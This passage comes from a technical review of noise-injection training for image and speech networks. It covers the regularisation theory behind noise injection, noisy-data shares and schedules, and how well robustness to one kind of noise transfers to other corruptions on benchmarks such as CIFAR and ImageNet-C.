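The new sum, with first derivatives, is approximately the change in loss when the image's contrast falls by a fraction q. Mid-grey pixels, with xᵢ = ½, contribute nothing to it, and black and white pixels contribute most. Mixing multiplies both sums by 1 − λ, so the effect of light impulse noise on the loss depends on the product (1 − λ)q.

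The formula shows that the network trains partly on lower-contrast images. Wiemann and colleagues call the first-derivative sum a Jacobian regularisation, meaning a penalty on sensitivity to the input, because the size of the loss gradient limits how large the sum can be. But this limit does not make the sum a penalty. If lower contrast reduces the loss, the sum is negative, and a steeper gradient makes it more negative.

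The approximation is also rougher than for Gaussian noise, and it works best when the impulse noise is light. A replaced pixel can jump from 0 to 1 however small q is. Wiemann and colleagues also drop the terms for pairs of pixels, because these scale with q² rather than q. These terms can still matter, though, since the highest q they use is 0.65, for which q² is 0.42, and a CIFAR image has far more pairs of values than single values.

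Clipping creates a similar shift in Gaussian noise. If noise pushes a white pixel above 1, clipping returns it to 1, but if noise pushes it below 1, the change remains. The pixel therefore changes by about −0.4σ on average, or −0.04 when σ = 0.1. This shift is proportional to σ rather than σ², so for weak noise it can affect the loss more than curvature does, particularly in images with many pure black or white pixels.

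### Noise at inner layers

Noise can also enter the representation, the numbers that an inner layer passes to the next. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the average effect of adding independent Gaussian noise to the input and to every inner layer. The main part is

R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² tr(Dₖᵀ S Dₖ)

Here k = 0 is the input and larger k are inner layers, σₖ is the noise level at layer k, and Dₖ holds the derivatives of the network's output scores with respect to that layer's values. The matrix S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. For squared error, R is the sum of the squared derivatives at each layer, weighted by the noise variance. For cross-entropy, S depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the label, and R is never negative. With noise at the input only, R is the slope part of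 the earlier expansion, and the network's own curvature is included in a remainder.

Noise at all layers puts more pressure on the later ones. Noise from the input and every earlier layer passes through the last layer, while only the input noise passes through the first. The derivative of the k-th layer therefore appears in k of the terms in R. In ReLU networks with six layers, the size of the layers' weight matrices did decrease towards the output after noisy training. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

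Camuto and colleagues also describe the penalty in terms of frequency. A wave's slope grows with its frequency, so a penalty on squared slopes is largest for high-frequency waves. They trained networks to fit sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Networks trained with either noise of variance 0.1 or R as an explicit penalty learned functions with less high-frequency content than networks trained with neither.

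To see how much R leaves out, they compared it with the remainder in randomly initialised networks, using CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house prices. R was larger at every noise variance from 0.1 to 4 and stayed larger during the first 100 training steps. On photographs of house numbers, training with R and training with actual noise of variance 0.1 gave similar test losses. These results support R as a description of noise in their networks, though they measured the remainder directly only at the start of training, before the networks had fitted much detail.

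### Where the expansion fails

The expansion uses the shape of the loss at one point to predict its average over a region. In *Noise Injection*, Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) connect Gaussian noise to the heat kernel, which describes how heat spreads through a material. Averaging over the noise blurs the loss as a function of the input in a similar way, with σ²/2 in place of time. The term (σ²/2) tr H describes only the start of this process. They show that the accuracy of the approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall, not only at the training points.

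Suppose the loss has a ripple cos(ax) along one input. Gaussian noise shrinks the ripple by a factor of exp(−a²σ²/2), while the expansion predicts 1 − a²σ²/2:

| aσ | Exact factor | Second-order expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1.00 |

When aσ = 2, the expansion turns the ripple upside down, although the noise actually almost removes it.

The rule that only (1 − λ)σ² matters fails in the same way. With λ = 0.5 and aσ = 2, the mixed loss keeps 57% of the ripple, because the clean half retains all of it. With λ = 0 and aσ = 1.41, (1 − λ)σ² is the same, but only 37% of the ripple remains. The expansion predicts that none remains in either case. Strong noise with a small weight is therefore not equivalent to weak noise with a large weight, so λ and σ need separate tuning.

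Image experiments often use strong noise. The earlier example from Rusak and colleagues used a noise level of 0.5. Before clipping, this noise moves an image about half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Derivatives at the original image give little information about the loss that far away.

The formula is inaccurate for ReLU networks even when the noise is weak. Their output is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks where two linear pieces meet, and evaluating the formula at a single training point misses those kinks. The fraction of inputs close enough for noise to push them across a kink is roughly proportional to σ, and each crossing changes the output by an amount roughly proportional to σ. The combined effect is therefore of order σ², the same order as the slope penalty.

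### Heavy noise and class averages

A different description holds at any noise level. If a fully flexible network trains with squared error on noisy copies only, its best output at x is a weighted average of the training labels, where example n has the weight

exp(−‖x − xₙ‖² / 2σ²)

This is kernel regression, which Koistinen and Holmström linked to training with noise. When σ is small, the nearest training examples dominate the average. When σ is very large, the weights are almost equal, and only small differences between them separate the classes. If the training inputs all have the same length ‖xₙ‖, these differences depend on how closely x matches each class's average input.

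Tahmassebpur and colleagues reached the same rule in a different way, for networks trained entirely on heavily corrupted inputs. Their theory covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Let q be the fraction of each input that noise has replaced, and d the number of values per input. As q approaches 1, the similarity between a clean test input and a noisy training input has a faint signal proportional to 1 − q and a random part proportional to 1/√d.

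Keeping only the largest terms gives the network's score for class i:

fᵢ(x) ≈ constant + B(1 − q)(N/C) · (1/d) Σₖ xₖ(x̄ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̄ₖ) + A √(N/(Cd)) ξᵢ

N is the number of training examples, C the number of classes, x̄⁽ⁱ⁾ the average clean input of class i, x̄ the overall average, and ξᵢ a random number with mean zero and variance one. Without the random term, the network would choose the class whose average best matches the test input, as a centroid classifier does. The network's depth, its activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) and the noise distribution affect only the constants.

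When the inputs are pure noise, the training examples are indistinguishable, so the network's response to a faint signal must be the same for every example. Summing these equal responses within each class gives the class average. Noise in individual images largely cancels in this sum, while the features the images share add up.

The formula also predicts how accuracy depends on the data. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (1 − q)²dN/C, so halving the surviving fraction of each input requires four times as many examples to keep the ratio the same. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the dependence on N and d at q = 0.97, using 1,000 to 4,000 handwritten digits enlarged to at most 64 by 64 pixels. The ratio should rise with Nd at a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes, and they measured a slope of 1.03.

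The first experiments used small ReLU networks and 54,210 training images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, items of clothing and cursive Japanese characters. Noise replaced each pixel with a random grey value with probability q. At q = 0.75, when people can barely recognise the images, the networks still classified about 80–90% of clean test digits correctly, and about 70–80% of the clothing and the characters. Random guessing would give 10%.

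To test the theory directly, they trained networks with 2,048 units per layer on 4,000 normalised images from each dataset. They fitted three constants in the formula at q = 0.97. The networks' scores, averaged over many noisy training sets, matched the predictions almost exactly, and the formula also reproduced the fall in accuracy as q rose towards 1. Results were similar with Gaussian noise and with deeper ReLU networks. As q fell below about 0.9, the real networks increasingly outperformed the formula's predictions, because they used information in the input beyond the class averages.

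The centroid rule works well on these datasets because their class averages are clearly different. An average handwritten 0 still looks like a 0, but averaging photographs of dogs in different positions would remove most of what identifies them. The experiments used fully connected networks and no clean training examples, so they don't cover a mixed loss with a substantial λ, where clean inputs supply detail that heavy noise would hide.

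## How much noisy data, and when in training

A small share of noisy examples can provide most of the robustness of a large share, as long as the noise in use matches the noise in training. Timing also matters, mainly because some schedules leave the network without clean examples, or without noisy ones, for long stretches.

### The noisy share

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images corrupted. The corruption was Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. They used three strengths of each type, with noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for Gaussian noise and widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 for blur. They trained ten networks per setting and tested them on clean images and on a fully corrupted test set.

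With strong salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces a fifth of the pixels, accuracy on corrupted images rose from about 25% with no noisy training images to about 91% when 10 to 20% of the training images were noisy. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91% or above. With the strongest blur, accuracy on blurred images rose from about 20% to more than 80%. For Gaussian noise, a noisy share of 5% was enough for a large gain. For all three corruptions, accuracy leveled off after a noisy share of about 10%.

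Larger shares of noisy data therefore add little robustness and can reduce clean accuracy. As the share grew, clean accuracy held steady at about 92% with mild corruption, declined with Gaussian noise levels of 0.3 and 0.5, and dropped by around 20% with moderate or strong blur.

One likely reason so few noisy images suffice is that, as with the mixed loss, poorly classified images influence training more. After clean training, this network classified more than 99% of its training images correctly. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on clean training images and 0.75 on noisy ones. As the correct class's score rises, the loss then falls at a rate of 0.01 for clean images and 0.25 for noisy ones. If 10% of the images are noisy, the clean images contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the average rate and the noisy ones contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, nearly three times as much.

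The 10% figure comes from favourable conditions, because the corruption was the same kind and strength in training and testing. A network that has to handle several kinds of noise, or unpredictable strengths, may need a larger share of noisy examples. A network with a smaller training set may also need a larger share, since 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images is still 4,500 images.

### Types of schedule

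Training can also spread the same amount of noise over time in different ways. A schedule sets the noise level or the noisy share for each epoch, meaning one pass over the training data:

- constant: the same level and share throughout
- decaying: strong noise at first, then steadily weaker, for example σ(t) = σ₀(1 − t/T) in epoch t of T
- easy-to-hard: clean data first, noisy data later
- hard-to-easy: noisy data first, clean data later
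- interleaved: repeated switches between clean and noisy epochs

Curriculum learning usually means starting with easy examples, but some papers use the name for schedules that start with the noisiest data. Schedules also differ in whether they drop the earlier data or keep some of it. A network that is no longer trained on one kind of data may lose its ability to handle it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

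### Interleaved noise

Wiemann and colleagues, who derived the effect of impulse noise on the loss, proposed the interleaved schedule. It alternates P clean epochs with L epochs in which every training image gets noise:

σ(t) = σ if t mod (P + L) ≥ P, and 0 otherwise

With P = 10 and L = 5, epochs 0 to 9 are clean, epochs 10 to 14 are noisy, and the cycle repeats.

Switching to noisy data can make the gradient jump, especially late in training, when the clean gradient has become small. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiply each noisy update by

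p = f · ‖g_clean‖ / ‖g_noisy‖

where ‖g_noisy‖ is the length of the current noisy gradient and ‖g_clean‖ is the average length in the last clean epoch. In plain gradient descent, this makes every noisy step f times as long as a typical clean step. The main experiments used f = 0.4. The method needs no extra passes through the network, so training takes no longer than usual.

The first experiment compared seven schedules on CIFAR-100, using a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) and impulse noise that replaced 65% of the pixels. The interleaved schedule, with P = 10 and L = 5, reached the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy test images. The easy-to-hard schedule ended with poor accuracy on clean images, and the hard-to-easy schedule lost its robustness late in training.

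Under the interleaved schedule, clean accuracy dropped sharply at the start of each noisy phase and then recovered. The network beat noise-only training on noisy images if training stopped during a noisy phase, so a single saved network may not have both advantages in full. None of the seven schedules used a constant mixture of clean and noisy images, so the comparison cannot show that alternating whole epochs works better than mixing both in every batch.

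The main experiments used one noisy epoch at a time and averaged the results over five random seeds. Wiemann and colleagues trained the WideResNet from scratch for 100 epochs. On ImageNet they started from pretrained networks and continued for 50 epochs with a ResNet-50 and 30 with a vision transformer (ViT). All values are error percentages, with standard errors:

| Network and data | Noise | Clean error | mCE |
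|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | None | 25.7 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 24.9 ± 0.3 | 47.5 ± 0.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Impulse | 24.8 ± 0.4 | 49.3 ± 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 25.8 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Gaussian | 25.5 ± 0.2 | 88.2 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Impulse | 25.1 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 0.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet | None | 20.1 ± 0.3 | 69.5 ± 0.4 |
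| ViT, ImageNet | Gaussian | 19.5 ± 0.2 | 66.1 ± 0.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet | Impulse | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 0.3 |

Part of the mCE gain comes from test corruptions that are themselves noise. Without them, Gaussian training noise improved the CIFAR-100 result by 3.9 points instead of 5.1. AugMix alone lowered the CIFAR-100 mCE much further than noise alone did, to 36.9, and adding interleaved Gaussian noise to AugMix lowered it to 35.3.

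Wiemann and colleagues conclude from the ImageNet results that impulse noise suits convolutional networks such as ResNets, while Gaussian noise suits transformers. The CIFAR-100 results fit this less well, because the WideResNet is also convolutional but had a lower mCE with Gaussian noise.

The ImageNet-C errors in the interleaved-noise study are surprisingly high. Its clean-trained ResNet-50 had 82.6% error at the mildest severity, compared with 25.8% on clean images. The clean-trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues had similar clean accuracy but averaged only 60.8% error across all severities. Differences between methods within the interleaved-noise study are therefore more informative than its absolute errors.

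### How solid the clean gains are

The claim that noisy training lowers clean error is more surprising than the claim that it improves robustness, and the evidence for it is weaker. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise reduced clean error by 0.8 points. The two standard errors of 0.3 give the difference a standard error of about 0.42, so the gain is about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. The ViT's gain of 0.6 points with Gaussian noise is about 1.7 standard errors. The ResNet-50's gain of 0.7 points with impulse noise is stronger, at about 3 standard errors. By comparison, the 5.1-point fall in mCE on CIFAR-100 is about 9 standard errors.

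Wiemann and colleagues added each kind of noise to five training methods on CIFAR-100, and clean error fell in nine of the ten comparisons and stayed the same in the other. However, they tuned how often to add noise for the best clean performance, which may exaggerate the gain.

The paper also describes its schedule inconsistently, both as one noisy epoch in every five and as one after every five clean epochs. Its main CIFAR-100 result for Gaussian noise is identical to the one it lists elsewhere for only 10 noisy epochs in 100.

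Larger noisy updates again improve robustness to corruption but reduce clean accuracy. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, raising f from 0.4 to 1 increased clean error from 24.9% to 25.6% and lowered mCE from 47.5 to 45.1. Without scaling, clean error was 27.6%, worse than with clean training, and mCE was 43.1. The factor f acts much like the weight on the noisy part of a mixed loss.

More frequent noise has a similar effect. The following results also come from the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, with 100 epochs of training in total:

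| Noisy epochs | Gaussian: clean error | Gaussian: mCE | Impulse: clean error | Impulse: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 25.4 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 24.9 | 50.4 |
| 33 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 25.3 | 49.0 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 25.3 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 |

Adding Gaussian noise in every other epoch gave the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) but raised clean error by 2.6 points. Adding noise in every epoch gave higher mCE and clean error than adding it in every other epoch, and with impulse noise the mCE was higher than after training without noise. Training on clean examples therefore also helps with corrupted images.

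The settings that preserved clean accuracy used little noise. If a fifth of the epochs are noisy and their steps are 0.4 times as long as clean steps, noisy steps make up about 9% of the total step length. In the German Aerospace Center study, most of the robustness appeared at a similar noisy share, 5 to 10%. The clean gains may come partly from the small amount of noise, and not only from the switching.

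### Starting with the noisiest speech

In *A Curriculum Learning Method for Improved Noise Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017), Braun, Neil and Liu tested a schedule they called accordion annealing (ACCAN), which starts with the hardest data. ACCAN controls the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal power, and every additional 10 dB makes the speech ten times as powerful relative to the noise.

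ACCAN starts training with speech at 0 dB only. Each time the error on a development set has not improved for five epochs, it adds speech at the next noise level, in 5 dB steps up to 50 dB, which is almost clean. The noisier speech stays in the mix, so training ends with the full range of noise levels.

Braun and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes sequences, on 15 hours of newspaper text read aloud. They trained with pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, and tested with both pink noise and babble, the sound of many people talking. The table gives word error rates in percent, with the noisy results averaged from 20 to −10 dB. Rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

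| Training | Clean speech | Pink noise | Babble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 13.8 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| Noise mixed in once | 17.3 | 51.7 | 68.4 |
| Fresh noise every epoch | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.0 |
| ACCAN | 15.9 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| ACCAN in reverse order | 14.6 | 38.8 | 48.2 |

Braun and colleagues' main result is that ACCAN reduced word errors by 31.4% relative to training in which they mixed in the noise only once. Most of that gain comes from drawing fresh noise in every epoch, combined with adding Gaussian noise to the audio features, which ACCAN also does. Compared with fresh noise in a constant range, ACCAN's order of noise levels reduced errors by only 3 to 4%, and it made recognition of clean speech worse.

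The gains were also uneven. In pink noise, ACCAN lowered the error rate from 37.6% to 33.7% at 0 dB but raised it from 12.8% to 15.9% at 20 dB. ACCAN reached its full range of noise levels only at epoch 190, so it had spent much more time on very noisy speech. Its effect resembles that of giving noisy examples more weight. The reverse order, which started with nearly clean speech, did no better in pink noise than constant training and only slightly better in babble.

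### Starting with clean data

The opposite order has worked well when the training data are noisy to begin with. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to remove the noise. They then trained DINOv2, a method that learns representations from unlabelled images, first on the denoised images and then on the noisy originals. They evaluated the representations by fitting a simple classifier to them and testing it on noisy images.

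On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a noise level of 0.39, this schedule reached 68.1% accuracy after 200 epochs, compared with 55.4% for training on noisy images throughout. After 1,000 epochs the gap had shrunk to 73.6% against 71.6%, so the schedule seems mostly to speed up learning. On the full ImageNet with a noise level of 1, it raised accuracy from 51.0% to 53.5%. An extra loss that kept the outputs for noisy images close to those for their denoised versions raised accuracy further, to 55.8%.

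Lu and colleagues also restarted the learning-rate schedule when they switched to noisy images, which could have helped by itself. In separate tests, starting with denoised images gave nearly twice the gain of the restart, and combining the two gave more than the sum of their gains. The order therefore mattered, but they compared it only with training on noisy images alone, not with training on a constant mixture of denoised and noisy ones.

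An easy-to-hard schedule can also cause forgetting. In *Brain-Informed Speech Separation for Cochlear Implants*, Gajecki, Althoff and Nogueira (2026) trained a network to pick out one of two speakers using a cue that indicates whom the listener is attending to. In use, the cue would come from brain recordings, but the experiments derived it from the target speech. During training, they raised the level of Gaussian noise on the cue in steps from 0.05 to 0.6. Afterwards, the network did worse with nearly clean cues than with moderately noisy ones. Keeping the cue clean 30% of the time throughout training gave more stable results across cue qualities.

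### Schedules against a constant mixture

The most direct comparison between a schedule and a constant mixture uses blur instead of noise. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Their schedule starts with strongly blurred images, moves to mild blur, and spends the last 160 epochs mostly on sharp images. It also replays some blurred images in the later stages. The mCE here is an unscaled average error:

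| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43 | 24.60 |
| Blurred to sharp, with replay | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| Blurred to sharp, without replay | 20.21 | 23.52 |
| Sharp to blurred | 14.95 | 35.98 |
| Constant, 20% blurred | 6.18 | 18.02 |
| Constant, 100% blurred | 67.67 | 68.16 |

Sharp-to-blurred training did badly, but it also spent 160 epochs at the strongest blur, so its result reflects the amount of blur as well as the order. Raj and colleagues attribute the poor result without replay to forgetting, but forgetting does not readily explain the high error on clean images, since the last 180 epochs used only sharp images.

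An earlier study, *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019), found that a network trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred images from the start did better than one that first spent 250 epochs on blurred images, even though both trained on the mixture for 500 epochs. However, order did matter in Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, where blur, contrast and colour gradually improved during training. Shuffling the order of the same image conditions made the network rely less on shapes, although that is a different measure from accuracy under noise.

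In the blur experiment by Raj and colleagues, the schedule with replay beat the constant 20% mixture by only 0.44 points of mCE and had a higher clean error. Elsewhere in the paper, the same schedule's mCE, averaged over three runs, is 18.78, worse than the constant mixture's 18.02.

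## Whether training on one noise protects against others

Training on one kind of noise protects a network mainly against that noise and corruptions that damage the input in a similar way. It can also make the network worse at handling quite different corruptions, such as fog. Early image studies found almost no protection beyond the training noise. Later studies, which used less extreme noise and kept clean images in every batch, found moderate protection against other corruptions.

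### Seven noises in speech recognition

Yin and colleagues trained a speech network with four inner layers on about 80 hours of newspaper text read aloud in quiet. They used white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, and recordings from a car, bus, cafeteria, restaurant, train station and park.

To make a noisy training example, they drew a noise type at random and then a signal-to-noise ratio from a normal distribution. They cut a random stretch from a recording of that noise, scaled it to give that ratio and added it to the speech. "No noise" could be one of the types, which kept some of the speech clean.

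A network trained only on clean speech got 4.31% of the words wrong on clean test speech. The table gives its word error rates, in percent, on noisy test speech:

| Test noise | 5 dB | 15 dB | 25 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77.2 | 21.2 | 5.5 |
| Restaurant | 46.9 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| Train station | 34.4 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Cafeteria | 25.3 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Park | 22.1 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Bus | 13.9 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
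| Car | 5.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

White noise does the most damage because it covers every frequency that speech uses. Car noise is mostly a low rumble, so it leaves most of the speech intact.

The first noisy training runs used a single noise at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio and no clean speech. Training helped most when its noise matched the noise in the test speech. With white noise, training at 5 dB gave the best results on tests at 5 dB, and training at 25 dB gave the best results at 25 dB. But training with white noise always raised the error on clean speech, and training at 5 dB made it about ten times as high.

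Yin and colleagues trained with three of the noises in this way and tested each network on all three:

| Training noise | White noise test | Car test | Cafeteria test |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Large gain | No gain | Gain if the training noise is mild |
| Car | No gain | Gain | Gain, largest with training at 10 dB |
| Cafeteria | Gain | Gain if the training noise is mild | Largest gain |

The pattern follows the frequencies each noise covers. White noise and car noise share few frequencies, and neither protected against the other. Cafeteria noise has a low rumble and a broad background hiss, so it overlaps with both. Mild white noise helped in the cafeteria test, which also fits the smoothing effect of weak noise. Training with strong white noise made recognition in car or cafeteria noise much worse. White noise could do little to help in the car test because car noise causes so few errors.

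Training on two noises protected against more kinds of noise than training on one. With white and car noise at 15 dB, the error fell in almost every noisy condition, including those with the five noises not used in training. With white and cafeteria noise, the error fell further in restaurant and train station noise, which resemble cafeteria noise, but recognition in car noise generally got worse.

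Adding clean speech to the training mix removed most of the damage to clean recognition and turned the drop in performance in car noise into a gain. Yin and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the network find features that survive noise because they contain the standard patterns of speech. The gain in car noise may also have a simpler cause, since speech in a car is nearly clean at most frequencies and so is closer to clean training examples than to examples with cafeteria noise.

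Varying the signal-to-noise ratio around 15 dB helped mostly against the two noises in the training mix. A spread of 10 dB worked best for those two, but for most of the other noises the best spread was at most 0.1 dB, which is almost no variation. A wide spread makes some of the training noise very loud, and loud noise that differs from the test noise makes the training speech less like the test speech.

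These results come from one network design and 333 test sentences. The training and test noise came from the same collection of recordings, so part of the gain from matched noise may be specific to those recordings.

### Early image results

Image networks at first showed much less transfer. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. Each network trained on one type of distortion, with its strength varying from image to image. Each network consistently beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. The humans saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

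Training sometimes slightly improved accuracy on other distortions and sometimes reduced it. The most striking failure involved salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. People find the two hard to tell apart, but a network trained on either one did little better on the other than random guessing (about 6% accuracy).

Training on more varied images did not protect networks against a noise left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight kinds of images each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on all the kinds of images they were trained on, but they got just 11 to 14% of images with the missing noise right. A network trained on that noise got more than 70% right.

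The same problem had appeared in networks first trained on clean photographs. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* reports preliminary experiments in which fine-tuning such networks on uniform noise did not improve their performance on salt-and-pepper noise.

The noise in the 2018 experiments was very strong. Salt-and-pepper noise replaced between 0 and 95% of the pixels, averaging 44% over the eight levels. Images with uniform noise were also converted to grey and reduced to 30% contrast. To recover an image from such strong noise, a network may need a method that suits only one kind of noise, such as ignoring outliers in salt-and-pepper noise.

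### Moderate Gaussian noise

Rusak and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2020. Their ResNet-50, fine-tuned with Gaussian noise on half of each batch, gained 10.2 points on ImageNet-C at a noise level of 0.5, the best level they tried. Accuracy also rose on the twelve corruptions other than noise, but by only 4.8 points, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

The gain varied across those twelve corruptions. Accuracy rose by 11 points for glass blur, 10 for pixelation, 9 for JPEG compression and 8 for defocus blur. It rose by 2 points for snow, did not change for brightness or contrast, and fell by 2 points for fog.

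Training on one noise also protected against others. Rusak and colleagues trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels and is not among the 15 test corruptions. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise and from 24% to 49% on impulse noise. Training on Gaussian noise at a level of 0.5 raised accuracy on impulse noise to 57%. Clipping may explain part of the impulse-noise gain. At that level, noise pushes about a third of mid-grey pixels to pure black or white, so the training images also contain a kind of impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise.

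Matching the test noise more closely in training improved accuracy on that noise but not on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues compared a fixed noise level of 0.5 with a level drawn for each image from the five that ImageNet-C uses, between 0.08 and 0.38. Drawing the level raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 58% to 67% but lowered it on the twelve other corruptions from 47.1% to 45.2%. The overall ImageNet-C scores barely reflect this difference, at 49.2% with drawn levels and 49.4% with the fixed level.

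### Why the image studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues attribute the failures in the 2018 experiments to noise strength, pointing out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger distortions. This is plausible, but neither team varied the strength in the other's setup. The two studies also differ in the number of classes, the test distortions and the use of a pretrained network. Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because fine-tuning on uniform noise had failed earlier.

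In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise raised the accuracy of Inception-v3, another image network, on ImageNet-C from 38.8% to only 42.7%. They trained from scratch, added noise to every image, and drew its level uniformly between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues got a larger gain when they fine-tuned the same type of network with a fixed noise level of 0.4 and kept half of each batch clean. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 49.5% overall, and from 33.5% to 43.8% on defocus blur.

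The two versions differ in several ways, including the average noise level, which was 0.2 for the noisy images of Ford and colleagues. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning, clean images and stronger noise. When Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with their own method, they got worse results than with fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning helps.

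### Learned adversarial noise

Gaussian noise is one of many ways to disturb each pixel at random. Rusak and colleagues searched for a more harmful kind of noise by training a second network, the generator, to turn Gaussian random numbers into noise that raises the classifier's loss. They fixed the noise's total size at roughly that of Gaussian noise with a level of 0.5, and made each pixel's noise independent of its neighbours'. The generator therefore controls only the shape of the noise distribution and cannot produce patterns tailored to an image.

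Adversarial noise training alternates between updating a noise generator and the classifier. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions of it. The earlier versions keep the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. A fresh generator replaces the old one at regular intervals, because a generator can end up producing only one kind of noise.

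The learned noise was much more damaging than Gaussian noise. Measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, Gaussian noise had to reach a size of 39 before the clean-trained network made a mistake on a typical image, while learned noise had to reach only 16. Training with Gaussian noise raised these thresholds to 75 and 32, and adversarial noise training raised them to 137 and 95.

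Much less of this improvement carried over to other corruptions. The table shows accuracy in percent for different versions of ResNet-50. Stylised images are photographs repainted in the style of other pictures, which makes texture less useful for recognising objects:

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
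| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Learned noise, linked pixels | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| Learned noise, linked pixels, with stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

Training with learned noise gave accuracy only 0.6 points higher than training with tuned Gaussian noise on the twelve corruptions other than noise. When the generator could link neighbouring pixels in three-by-three patches, the noise looked more like snowflakes and accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, but the average over the twelve corruptions did not improve. AugMix, which trains without noise, did better on these twelve corruptions than any network trained with noise alone.

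### Fine detail and broad shapes

Spatial frequency explains much of this pattern. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and shading, and high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and grain. Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies. The noise therefore hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes.

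A simple calculation shows how a network should respond. Suppose one wave has variance S across clean images, and noise adds variance N. The best linear estimate of the clean wave multiplies the noisy one by

S / (S + N)

With N = 1, a low-frequency wave with S = 100 keeps 99% of its size, while a high-frequency wave with S = 0.1 keeps only 9%. A classifier trained on noisy images should rely less on fine detail for the same reason, even though it does not need to reconstruct the image.

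Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested this account in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by adding a single wave of fixed size to the test images, one frequency at a time. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but increased them somewhat at the lowest ones. When they added random noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the clean-trained network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

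Corruptions differ in the frequencies they affect. Blur and pixelation mainly remove or change fine detail, so a network that relies less on detail has less to lose. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added noise to every training image, with levels of up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet:

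| Test images | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, clean training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
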